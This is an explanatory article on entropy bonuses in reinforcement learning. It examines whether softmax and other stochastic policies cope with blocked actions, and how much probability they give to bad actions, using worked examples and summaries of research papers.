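# Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning: do they make policies robust when an action is unavailable, and how much probability do softmax policies give to bad actions?

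## What an entropy bonus does to a policy, and the two claims made about it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An entropy bonus is an extra term in the agent's training objective that grows with the randomness of its choices. Designers commonly add it to keep the agent exploring while it learns. Some authors also claim that it helps after training, because an agent that spreads its choices over several good actions can use another when its usual action is unavailable. The same authors often warn that the usual form of the bonus leaves some probability on every action, including the dangerous ones.

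### The decision problem and its deterministic solution

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the process never ends. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

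Once the agent knows the action values, ordinary reward maximisation gives it no reason to randomise. The value of a policy that mixes actions is a weighted average of those actions' values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Moving all the probability onto the action with the highest value therefore never lowers this average, and raises it if the mixture included a worse action. This holds in every state, because once the agent knows the present state, the past doesn't help predict the future. So there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it gives probability 1 to a single action in each state.

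Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) state in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that this result requires the agent to observe the full state. An agent that cannot tell two situations apart may do better by randomising between the actions that suit each. A smaller qualification is that when two actions tie for the highest value, every mixture of them is also optimal, so the ordinary objective allows randomising between them but never requires it.

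### From the entropy term to the softmax policy

The usual measure of randomness is Shannon entropy:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. It is largest when all actions are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the number of actions, which is about 2.30 for ten actions using natural logarithms.

Take a problem with a single state, in which the agent chooses once and each action has a fixed value Q(a). Adding the entropy with a weight α gives the objective

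J(π) = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π)

The weight α is the temperature, which some papers write as τ or λ. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives a short derivation, needing no calculus, of the policy that maximises a closely related objective. That objective penalises the policy's distance from a reference policy. When the reference is uniform, it differs from J only by a constant, so the same steps find the policy that maximises J.

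First define a candidate policy

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(Q(a)/α) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = α log p(a) + α log Z. Substituting this for Q(a) in the objective turns it into

J(π) = α log Z − α Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/p(a)]

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and p, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so J reaches its maximum, α log Z, only when π = p.

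This is the softmax policy, also known as the Boltzmann policy. Two of its properties matter for everything that follows. The exponential function is never zero, so every action keeps some probability, however low its value. And the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values, measured in units of the temperature:

π(a)/π(b) = exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/α)

Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving α, so one can tell little from the temperature about how random a policy is without knowing the scale of the rewards.

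In a small example, one state has ten actions. Action a₁ is worth 1.00, a₂ is worth 0.95, and the remaining n = 8 are bad and worth 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials are e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 for a₁, e⁹·⁵ ≈ 13,360 for a₂ and e⁰ = 1 for each bad action, so Z is about 35,394.

| Action | Value | Softmax probability at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.00 | 62.2% |
| a₂ | 0.95 | 37.7% |
| eight bad actions together | 0 each | 0.02% |

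The expected value of this policy is about 0.981, compared with 1.000 for always taking a₁. Its entropy is 0.665, which adds 0.067 after multiplication by α, so J is about 1.047. Always taking a₁ gives a J of 1.000, because a deterministic policy has no entropy. Choosing uniformly among the ten actions maximizes entropy, but its expected value is 0.195 and its J is 0.425. The softmax policy keeps substantial probability on a second choice while its expected reward falls about 2% below the maximum.

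Zhang, Chang and Gao describe both limits of the softmax policy in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. The policy approaches the deterministic one that always takes the best action as the temperature α falls towards zero, and approaches the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability regardless of its value, as α grows without limit.

### Entropy of the present choice and entropy of the future

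In problems with more than one state, "entropy bonus" can mean either of two objectives. These are the same when there is only one state, so the distinction did not matter in the example above.

The simpler objective is common in policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used A3C and PPO, which adjust a policy's parameters directly so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. The update also pushes up the policy's entropy at each state the agent visits in training. The returns contain only ordinary reward, so an action gets no credit for leading to a state where the agent will be able to choose freely.

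Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning puts the entropy into the return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning treats the entropy of every future choice as reward, so the agent plans for it. The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic (SAC). Haarnoja and colleagues show that the optimal policy in each state is a softmax over a "soft" action value, which includes the discounted entropy of later choices. The soft value leaves out the entropy of the present choice because that entropy is the same whichever action the agent draws.

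Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to the goal by one route, and the right door opens into a room with two routes to the goal. All three routes earn the same reward, without discounting. With a bonus on the present choice only, the doors have equal value, so the agent takes each half the time. The left route then has probability 1/2, and each route through the room has probability 1/4. In maximum-entropy RL, the right door is worth an extra α log 2, the entropy term for the even choice behind it. The softmax formula converts this into odds of exp(log 2), or 2 to 1, in favour of the right door, so each of the three routes has probability 1/3. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that, in general, the maximum-entropy objective maximises the entropy of the agent's whole course of behaviour, whereas a greedy rule maximises entropy only at the current step.

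The two effects have no settled names. Schulman and colleagues refer to a "naive" and a "proper" version, and describe the penalty in their objective as a penalty for mental effort. The naive version includes only the immediate effort of an action and ignores the effort it causes later. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, say that most work on "entropy regularized" RL does not separate the two effects in any depth. They propose "entropy cost" for the term that acts on the present choice and "entropy reward" or "bonus" for the term inside the return. Many policy-gradient papers use "bonus" in the opposite sense. Yu, Zhang and Xu also warn against treating the entropy cost as a one-step reward. Such a reward would depend on the next state and so could favour one action over another, whereas the entropy cost applies to the whole distribution over actions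 in the current state and does not distinguish between them.

The two objectives are still related. *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes entropy regularisation of the present choice as "greedier" than the maximum-entropy objective, and proves that this regularisation maximises a lower bound on that objective as long as successive policies stay close during training. When Schulman and colleagues trained both versions on Atari video games for 320 million frames, the proper version did as well as the naive one or possibly better. They used a temperature of 0.01 and settings tuned for the naive version. Yu and colleagues call that result not very conclusive, which is reasonable because the comparison covered a handful of games with three random seeds each.

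Maximum-entropy RL is also still rare in on-policy methods, which learn only from data gathered by the current policy. Choe and Kim (2024), in *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, suspect this is because the entropy reward is hard to manage. They therefore estimate future entropy separately from future task reward and give it its own discount factor.

"Entropy" has other meanings in the field. Taricco (2026), in the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists several, including the entropy of action choices, of whole trajectories, and of the states and actions an agent visits. State entropy, the spread of the states an agent visits, differs from the spread of its choices in any one state. An agent can choose actions at random in every state and still visit only a small part of its environment. Taricco stresses that entropy is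 not universally beneficial and that these quantities, though mathematically related, are not interchangeable. Evidence about one therefore does not automatically support a claim about another.

### The two claims

The idea that randomness makes policies robust came before its application to blocked actions. Haarnoja and colleagues wrote in 2017 that an agent able to perform a task in several ways has "more options to recover from perturbations". They cited earlier work by Brian Ziebart on robustness to uncertain dynamics, and later authors have proved theorems about robustness to changed rewards and dynamics. The claim about blocked actions and the warning about bad actions both come from three papers that make nearly the same argument.

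Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization for Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a self-driving car that has several optimal routes to its goal. If an accident happens on its chosen route, the car can switch to another optimal one "without additional computation of a new optimal route". They conclude that learning all the optimal actions is better for robustness than learning only one. Entropy regularisation yields a policy that does this, but they criticise its softmax form because it tends to give "non-negligible probability mass" to non-optimal actions, even those with values low enough to dismiss, and this tendency worsens as the number of actions grows.

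Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) make both points in a single paragraph of *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*. They write that a stochastic solution is preferable where exploration or "dealing with unexpected situations" is important. The drawback, they add, is that a softmax policy puts non-negligible probability on non-optimal actions at every step, which may produce policies that "may not be safe to execute".

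The fullest statement of the robustness claim is in the opening of Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that deterministic policies cope badly when the suggested action is "suddenly unavailable or forbidden", and that a multi-modal policy does better because it has alternatives, giving positive probability to both optimal and near-optimal actions. Their example is again a car. The state is the car's departure point and destination, and the policy suggests a route. If that route is congested, a multi-modal policy can supply another, while a deterministic policy needs a new computation to do so. In the next paragraph, they write that a softmax policy gives non-negligible probability to all actions, "including those really terrible and dismissible ones", which may be unsafe.

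In Lee and colleagues' car example, several routes are all optimal. A softmax policy splits its probability evenly among exact ties at any temperature, so the second choice is always as likely as the first. Li and colleagues' example also includes near-optimal routes, which is more realistic, and the second choice's probability then depends on the temperature. In the example above, the value of a₂ is 0.05 below that of a₁, a gap of half the temperature, so a₂ keeps 38% of the probability.

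The two claims are compatible because they compare the softmax policy with different alternatives. The robustness claim compares it with a deterministic policy, which has no second choice, and the safety claim compares it with a policy that gives some actions exactly zero probability. All three papers favour such sparse policies, which keep several good actions and drop the rest, and the case for them combines both claims. Either claim could fail on its own, since a second choice may help only under certain kinds of failure, and the probability on bad actions may be too small to matter. In the example, the agent picks one of the eight bad actions about once in 4,400 choices. Whether that is "non-negligible" depends on the temperature, the number of bad actions, how often the agent acts and what a bad action does.

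### What "unavailable" can mean

Li and colleagues leave the phrase "unavailable or forbidden" without a definition, and it covers at least four situations.

- An announced block: an action is unavailable, and the agent learns this before it chooses.
- A silent failure: the agent chooses an action, but nothing happens or something else happens instead, as when a robot sends a command to a jammed motor.
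- An obstacle further along the path: the chosen action works as usual, but the course it starts on is closed at some later point.
- A forbidden or harmful action: the agent can still take the action and it will still take effect, but it should not.

The congested route fits none of these cases perfectly. A driver can still use a congested road, so strictly speaking the jam lowers the route's value but leaves the action available. If the car receives a report of the jam before setting out and treats the route as closed, the case is an announced block. In the version by Lee and colleagues, the accident happens on the route already selected. If the car meets it on the way, it faces an obstacle further along the path and is already in a new state, so the probabilities the policy gave to whole routes at departure no longer matter. The outcome depends on which turnings the policy might take at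 the car's current junction, and whether any of them still leads to the goal.

A forbidden action raises a different problem from an unavailable one, because the agent can still take it. A closed gate stops a car whatever its policy is, but a no-entry sign stops the car only if its policy takes account of the sign. If it doesn't, the car will drive down the forbidden road with whatever probability the policy still gives that road.

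## Does a stochastic policy keep a usable second choice?

The claim that an entropy bonus helps when an action is unavailable depends on four premises. Lee et al. and Li et al. state the first two and assume the other two without stating them.

1. A deterministic policy stores only one action for each state, so it has no alternative when that action is unavailable.
2. A policy trained with an entropy bonus stores several good actions.
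3. Once the blocked action drops out, the remaining probability falls mainly on good actions.
4. The substitute still turns out well after the agent has taken it.

The premises are easiest to test when the block is announced, because the agent knows which action is unavailable before it chooses. None of the premises holds in general, and exceptions are common.

### What an agent stores besides its first choice

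A deterministic policy stored as one action per state doesn't specify what to do when that action is unavailable. But many agents that behave deterministically store more than this. Q-learning, for example, estimates a value for every action in every state, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest value. In the earlier example with ten actions, when a₁ (worth 1.00) is unavailable, such an agent takes a₂ (worth 0.95), the best of the remaining nine. It only has to compare nine stored values, without planning or learning again, so the new computation that Li and colleagues say a deterministic policy needs to find an alternative is small here. The agent also never picks a bad action by chance.

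A stored ranking is enough even when actions are often unavailable. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, study problems in which a random subset of the actions is available on each visit to a state, and the agent sees the subset before it chooses. They prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses one fixed ranking of the actions in each state and takes the highest-ranked action available. With ten actions, the agent can therefore store one ranking per state instead of a separate choice for each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets.

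The proof uses the fact that an available action's value depends on its reward and where it leads, and the other available actions affect neither. So if action j is strictly better than action k in one subset of available actions, k can't be better than j in another. The result requires that the probability of each subset depend only on the agent's current state. Under that condition, the best response to announced blocks is deterministic.

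A stochastic policy therefore has an advantage over agents that store a single action and no usable ranking. The algorithm DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) produces such agents for continuous control, where an action is a list of real numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints. It trains one network, the actor, to output a single action for each state, and a second, the critic, to estimate the value of any action it is given. If the actor's choice were unavailable, a programmer could use the critic to search for another good action. But the search would have to cover a continuous range, and the critic's estimates are least reliable for actions the agent has seldom tried. Q-learning has a milder form of the same weakness, since its ranking is only as good as its estimates for the lower-ranked actions.

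Policy-gradient agents with discrete actions are an intermediate case. They store a probability for every action. Without an entropy bonus, training pushes the best action's probability towards 1, and the small probabilities left on the others may not rank them by value, because they depend partly on chance events in training, such as which actions the agent sampled early. With the bonus, the policy settles at the softmax form, in which a more valuable action always has a higher probability, so the agent has a second choice that it might otherwise lack.

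### Policies with one peak and policies with several

The softmax formula gives a₂ its share of the probability only if the agent's policy can represent a softmax distribution. A policy over a short list of actions can, because it has a separate number for each action. A policy over continuous actions needs a formula for a probability density, usually that of a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each state, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. Wang, Liu and Pan (2025), in *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization*, observe that most leading algorithms for continuous control use either a deterministic policy or a Gaussian with a single peak. The maximum-entropy algorithm SAC normally uses a Gaussian.

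A Gaussian policy has only one peak, so it can't concentrate probability on two separate routes. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar by steering at −1 or at +1, with a tolerance of 0.2 either way. A Gaussian centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets through about 95% of the time. The other gap is 20 standard deviations away, so in practice the robot will never choose it, just as under a deterministic policy. If the Gaussian is instead centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, which is the spread of an even split between the two gaps, the robot steers through a gap only 19% of the time and into the region between them 57% of the time. A mixture of two narrow Gaussians, one centred on each gap with half the probability, gets through 95% of the time and uses both gaps equally.

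Raising the temperature doesn't help, because more entropy makes a Gaussian wider without giving it a second peak. He, Neumann and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*, using a problem with one state, a continuous action and two reward peaks. They ran a gradient-based search 100 times for the best Gaussian and for the best mixture of two Gaussians. At temperatures from 0.225 to 0.3, the best Gaussian sat between the two peaks, while the mixture covered both and earned more reward. From 0.325 upwards, the Gaussian had no stationary point (a mean and width at which the objective's gradient is zero), while the mixture still had stationary points at temperatures up to 0.45.

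He and colleagues also prove that a Gaussian on an unbounded range of actions has no stationary point when the temperature α is more than twice r_max, the largest possible size of the reward. Widening the Gaussian raises the entropy term at a rate of α per unit of log width, whatever the current width, and can lower the expected reward at a rate of at most 2r_max. Above that threshold, widening therefore always increases the objective, so the width grows without limit.

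He et al. report that the share of two-peaked solutions among the mixture's stationary points rose with the temperature. At low temperatures, both components often ended up on the same peak. So a policy class that can represent two routes makes a second choice possible, but whether the trained policy has one also depends on the temperature and the training.

Researchers have tried several richer classes of policy. *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning*, from 2018, passes the state and some random noise through a neural network, which outputs the action. The distribution of actions can then take any shape that the network can produce, but the entropy of such a policy is hard to calculate. One of the paper's two designs, a normalising flow, uses only invertible steps, so the probability of each action can still be computed. The other allows any network and trains a separate classifier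 to estimate the probabilities. When a simulated arm could reach for either of two targets, a Gaussian policy always went to the same one, while the flow policy sometimes went to each.

The paper's closest test of a blocked option is a task in which a four-legged robot first learns to run in any direction and then has to run between walls. After a million further training steps in a wide hallway, the robot with the implicit policy scored 4,306 on average. A robot that started with DDPG's deterministic policy scored 3,677, and one that started untrained scored 522. All the robots kept learning after the walls appeared, so the comparison measures how good a starting point each policy was for more training, not whether the robot had a second choice ready to use.

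Wang and colleagues question whether entropy is the right quantity to reward in the first place. It pushes a policy towards uniformity, they argue, and does not specifically favour several peaks. Their alternative rewards the distance between actions. In each state, the algorithm draws pairs of actions x and y from the policy and adds to the objective

D(s) = E[log δ(x, y)]

where δ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The logarithm is there for a reason. With the plain average distance, a policy could score well by placing all its actions in two tiny clusters far apart. Under the logarithm, two nearly identical actions contribute a large negative number, so each cluster must also have some spread. The measure needs only samples, which suits networks whose action probabilities nobody can calculate. During training, the algorithm adjusts the weight of this term automatically to hold the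 diversity near a chosen target.

Wang and colleagues tested their method in three simulated mazes, where a ball earns 100 points for reaching any one of several goals. For each algorithm, they picked the highest temperature that still gave the best success rate and trained with five random seeds. Their preferred version uses an "amortised" actor, a network that turns the state and some noise directly into an action. It consistently learned to reach the most goals, as did soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2017. SAC had trouble learning to reach more than one goal even at a high temperature, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its action distribution having a single peak. The amortised actor also trained faster than a version built on a diffusion model, which produces each action by removing noise over many steps. On a standard walking task, 1,000 training steps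 took 21 seconds with the amortised actor and 85 seconds with the diffusion model.

Wang and colleagues did block some options, by removing half the goals or placing obstacles on the shortest paths after training. They counted a success if at least one of five independent attempts reached a goal, and the amortised version did best in every maze. They explain that a varied policy gets past the obstacles by chance. Such a policy has five chances to find an open route, so the result is evidence that variety helps over repeated trials. The experiment does not test whether an agent picks a good alternative when it learns of a block before choosing.

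He and colleagues use a simpler design, a mixture policy, in which one part of the network chooses among five Gaussians and the agent draws its action from the chosen one. SAC's first version also used a mixture, and He and colleagues suspect that its designers dropped it because they lacked a good way to train it. SAC works best when it can calculate how a small change in the network's parameters changes the action and hence its value, but the discrete choice of a Gaussian interrupts that calculation. He and colleagues instead calculate the effect for every Gaussian and weight each by its probability.

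On 57 benchmark environments, with ten random seeds each, mixtures performed about as well as single Gaussians, though a few robot-manipulation tasks showed gains of more than 20%. The advantage was larger on three classic control problems when the reward gave little guidance before the goal. One of these is MountainCar, in which a car must drive back and forth to build enough momentum to climb a hill. In a sample run, the policy at the starting position often had several peaks when the reward gave little guidance. With a more informative reward, it soon moved nearly all its probability to one extreme action, and the second peak disappeared once the learned values clearly favoured that action. These benchmarks measure how well agents learn a fixed task and do not remove an action after training, so similar performance on them is weak evidence for or against mixtures coping better when an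 action is blocked.

### Removing the blocked action

When a block is announced, the simplest way to use a stochastic policy is to set the blocked action's probability to zero and divide the others by what remains:

π(a | a₁ blocked) = π(a) / (1 − π(a₁))

Programmers usually do this with an action mask. The network scores each action, and the mask replaces the blocked action's score with a very large negative number before the softmax, which makes its probability zero and rescales the others. With a softmax policy in a one-state problem, the result is exactly the policy that maximises the entropy-regularised objective over the remaining actions, because removing a₁ changes only the sum Z in the formula.

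Rescaling multiplies every remaining probability by the same factor, whether the action is good or bad. In the example with eight bad actions, a₁ had a probability of 62.2%, so the factor is about 2.6. The table shows the result at α = 0.1 and adds two cases with more bad actions, each still worth 0.

| Bad actions | a₂ before the block | Bad actions together, before | a₂ after the block | Bad actions together, after | Expected reward after |
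|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.7% | 0.02% | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.949 |
| 1,000 | 36.7% | 2.7% | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0.884 |
| 10,000 | 29.4% | 22.0% | 57.2% | 42.8% | 0.543 |

With eight bad actions, the premise holds easily. With 10,000, the agent picks a bad action more than 40% of the time after the block. The odds of a₂ against any single bad action are about 13,360 to 1 both before and after the block. But the block removes the largest share of the good probability, so the many bad actions together make up more of what remains. An agent that ranks the actions and takes the best one left would earn 0.95 in every row.

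The quality of the alternative matters as well as the number of bad actions. If a₂ were worth 0.5, it would have only 0.7% of the probability before the block. Rescaling would raise this to 95% with eight bad actions, but to only 13% with 1,000. If a₁ were the only good action, rescaling would leave the agent choosing evenly among bad ones, and a ranking would do no better.

The probability that a₂ has before the block matters very little. At a temperature of 0.01, the value gap of 0.05 between a₁ and a₂ is five times the temperature, so a₂ has less than 1% of the probability. But a₂ is e⁹⁵ times as likely as any one bad action, so after rescaling it receives almost all the probability, even with 10,000 bad actions. As the temperature falls towards zero, the rescaled softmax approaches the rule of taking the second-best action. So if blocks are always announced, the need for a second choice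 is no reason to use a high temperature. A low temperature gives a better substitute, provided that the computer stores the very small probabilities accurately and training has estimated them well.

A silent failure reverses this conclusion. Suppose a₁ does nothing when the agent chooses it, and the agent stays in the same state and draws again. It will keep drawing until it gets an action other than a₁, so the first action that takes effect has exactly the probabilities in the table. This takes longer when a₁ has more probability. With eight bad actions, the agent needs 2.6 draws on average at α = 0.1 and about 150 at α = 0.01. A deterministic agent would repeat a₁ forever unless it had some way to detect the failure. Randomness therefore helps here, but only if a failed attempt does little harm beyond the lost time.

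### Whether the substitute still turns out well

So far the agent has made only one choice. In longer problems, an action's stored value includes the reward the agent expects from later actions, and an agent trained without blocks learned those values when every action was always available. Rescaling the probabilities of the remaining actions keeps those values. This is sound if the block affects only the present choice, because the same actions will be available later as in training. If the block lasts, the values may be wrong.

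Suppose an agent at a road junction has three choices, with no discounting and α = 0.1. It can cross a bridge, worth 1.00, take a detour, worth 0.80, or take a river road to a second junction. There it can cross the same bridge from another ramp, for a reward of 0.95, or turn back, for a reward of 0. The river road itself brings no reward, and the entropy of the choice at the second junction is too small to matter, so the river road's stored value is about 0.95. At the first junction, the agent learns that it can't cross the bridge.

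The river road now has the highest stored value of the remaining routes. The rescaled softmax favors it over the detour by exp(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5 to 1, so the policy chooses it with 82% probability. The outcome depends on what is wrong with the bridge.

| What is closed | Best remaining stored value | Rescaled softmax | New calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first ramp only | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
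| The whole bridge, for the rest of the trip | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Both ways of using the old values work well if only the first ramp is closed. The river road was a good second choice only because it led to the bridge, so it leads nowhere if the whole bridge is closed, and the right choice is the detour. The softmax policy takes the detour 18% of the time, so it does slightly better than the ranking, but it still gets less than a fifth of the available reward.

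The car example avoids this problem by treating a whole route as one action, so after picking another route the car has no later choices that the closure could affect. This works as long as the announcement removes every route that uses the closed road. If two routes share a closed bridge and the car rules out only the one it had planned to take, it may choose the other and arrive at the same bridge.

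Stored values can also mislead the agent when an action is blocked briefly but repeatedly. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with two states. In the first, the agent can stay or go to the second, and either choice earns 1/2. In the second, Up earns 1 but is available only with probability p, and Down earns 0. Both actions return the agent to the first state. An agent that ranks actions by values calculated as if Up were always available will always go to the second state, earning 1/2 on one step and p on average on the next. An agent that stays in the first state earns 1/2 on every step, which is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.2, going earns an average of 0.35 per step and staying earns 0.50.

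Randomising doesn't correct the mistake. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values calculated as if Up were always available are 7.37 for going to the second state and 7.13 for staying. A softmax over these values at α = 0.1 gives going a probability of about 91%. The agent always knows which actions are available when it chooses, and it picks sensibly among them. Its error comes one step earlier, when it moves to a state whose best action will often be unavailable.

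### Training with announced blocks

One solution is to let the blocks occur during training, so that the learned values reflect them. Boutilier and colleagues show that Q-learning needs only a small change. The ordinary update estimates the value of the next state from its best action, while the modified update uses the best action available there at the time, and so averages over blocks as the agent meets them. If the agent stores a separate value for each state and action and keeps trying them all, the values converge to the correct ones.

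When each action's availability is independent of the others', the expected reward of a ranking is the sum of each action's reward times the probability that it is available and every higher-ranked action is not. In the ten-action example, if a₁ and a₂ are each available 80% of the time and the bad actions are always available, the ranking's expected reward is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.952. A softmax policy at α = 0.1, with its probabilities rescaled over the available actions, has an expected reward of 0.940. The difference is small, and nearly all of it comes from the softmax policy sometimes taking a₂ when a₁ is available.

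Boutilier and colleagues also applied their model to a road map of the San Francisco Bay Area. A bridge was open with probability p, and each of the other road segments was open half the time. The agent could also wait, at a cost. As p fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the optimal policy spread its journeys over more routes, and the expected trip time rose only gradually. The objective contained no entropy term, so the agent gave up no reward for randomness. It kept alternative routes available because it had planned for closures.

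Large problems are harder, because the agent can't store a separate value for each state and has to estimate values with a shared formula, such as a neural network. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*, show that the modified Q-learning can then diverge. Their example has two states, left and right, and two actions that move the agent to the state of the same name. All rewards are zero, so every value should be zero. The formula uses one weight θ for moving right and sets that action's value to θ in the left state and 2θ in the right state. Suppose θ starts at −5 and the agent moves from left to right, where only the right action is available. The update moves θ from −5 towards 2θ, which is −10. If training repeats this transition, θ falls without limit. Ordinary Q-learning, which doesn't account for the missing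 action, settles at −4 here, which is stable but also wrong.

Chandak and colleagues therefore use a policy-gradient method, in which the policy receives the set of available actions along with the state and gives probability only to actions in that set. They prove that, under standard conditions, the gradient converges to zero, which Q-learning with a shared formula does not guarantee. They compared the methods on three tasks, with 30 trials of each:

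- finding routes in San Francisco from random starting points,
- steering a robot through a maze with 16 unreliable actuators,
- recommending products from a stock of 100, some of them unavailable.

In the main comparison, each action was available 80% of the time. Q-learning performed about as well as the new methods on the road map, where it could store every value separately, and did slightly better when the researchers varied the availability. In the maze, Q-learning eventually reached the same performance as the new methods but varied more between trials. On the recommendation task, it stopped improving early and ended with a worse policy.

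These policies are stochastic, but they maximise expected reward without an entropy bonus. The experiments therefore support telling the agent during training which actions are available, but they don't show whether an entropy bonus would add anything. Chandak and colleagues give one reason to prefer a stochastic policy to a fixed ranking. The best policy may be random if a shared formula treats different states as the same, just as it may when the agent observes its state only partly, but neither case depends on an action being blocked.

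Neither model covers actions that stay blocked. Both assume that the set of available actions depends only on the current state, not on what the agent saw earlier. A bridge that stays closed breaks this assumption, because an agent that has found it closed once knows something about which actions are available at every later junction that leads to it. Boutilier and colleagues mention research on this case, which began with the "Canadian Traveller Problem" of finding a fast route through a road network when some roads turn out to be unusable. They note that exact solutions are intractable in general and that none of the existing methods carries over easily to their own setting.

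The direct remedy is to include the list of blocked actions in the state, so that the agent can learn different values for each list. If ten actions may each be blocked, this multiplies the number of states by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An agent trained without the list has to recalculate its values when it learns of a lasting block. This is true even if its policy is stochastic, so it still needs the "additional computation" that Lee and colleagues hoped to avoid.

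## How much probability a softmax policy gives to bad actions

Lee et al. and Nachum et al. both call the probability that a softmax policy gives to non-optimal actions "non-negligible", but neither gives a figure. This probability depends on how many bad actions there are, how far their values lie below the best one, and the temperature. In realistic cases, it can be anywhere from tiny to more than half.

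### An upper limit on the bad actions' share

Suppose a state has n bad actions, each worth at least Δ less than the best action a*. For any bad action b, the softmax formula gives

π(b) = π(a*) · exp(−(Q(a*) − Q(b))/α) ≤ exp(−Δ/α)

because π(a*) is at most 1 and the gap in value is at least Δ. Adding up the n bad actions gives a limit on their total share:

π(bad) ≤ n · exp(−Δ/α)

In the running example, the bad actions are worth 1 less than a₁, so Δ is 1. With eight bad actions and α = 0.1, the limit is 8e⁻¹⁰, or 0.036%. The true share is lower, at 0.023%, because a₂ also has some of the probability. With more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) bad actions, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless.

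The share grows at most in proportion to n, but it depends exponentially on the gap divided by the temperature. The table gives the true shares.

| Temperature | 8 bad actions | 1,000 bad actions | 10,000 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000001% | 0.00015% | 0.0015% |
| 0.1 | 0.023% | 2.7% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 79% | 97% |

With eight bad actions, doubling the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies their share by 130.

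A designer can also turn the limit round. To keep the bad actions' share below some small number δ, it is enough that

Δ ≥ α · ln(n/δ)

At a temperature of 0.1, keeping the combined share of 1,000 bad actions to one in a million requires a gap of at least 0.1 × ln(10⁹), or about 2.07, which is twice the gap in the example. Doubling the temperature doubles the required gap, but having ten times as many bad actions, or a tenth of the allowed share, adds only 0.23 to it.

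Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect of the number of actions with a point that moves on a plane with four reward peaks. The action is a velocity, with each component between −3 and 3. They divide the possible velocities into 9 actions and then into 49, and map how much return each policy loses from every starting position. The increase to 49 actions hurts the softmax policy more than the sparse policy they propose, but they show this only in shaded maps, without numbers.

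Dividing actions more finely raises the bad actions' share when bad actions multiply faster than good ones. That is likely when the agent must combine many separate decisions into one action and only a few combinations work. If each of the ten actions in the running example instead became ten near-identical copies, there would be 20 good actions and 80 bad ones, and the bad actions' share would still be 0.023%.

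### Small chances over many steps

An agent usually makes many choices, so a small share at each step can add up. If the chance of a bad action is p at every step, the chance of at least one in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If a policy has a p = 0.0226% chance of taking a bad action at each step, its chance of taking at least one is about 20% over 1,000 steps and 90% over 10,000. With 1,000 bad actions at the same temperature, p is 2.7% and the chance of taking at least one is 94% over 100 steps.

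To keep the chance of taking a bad action at any point in a run of T steps below ε, the designer can replace δ with ε/T, which gives a required gap of α · ln(nT/ε). With eight bad actions, 1,000 steps and a 1% limit on the whole run, the gap must be at least 1.36 at α = 0.1. The example's gap of 1 is too small at that temperature but would be large enough at α = 0.073. The required gap grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at α = 0.1 a run a thousand times as long needs a gap only 0.69 larger.

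These figures assume that the agent faces the same choice at every step. The actual risk depends on the number of steps at which a seriously damaging action is possible. A car on an empty road may have no such action available for most of a journey, and an agent that plans for its own future randomness may avoid places where a random action could do serious damage.

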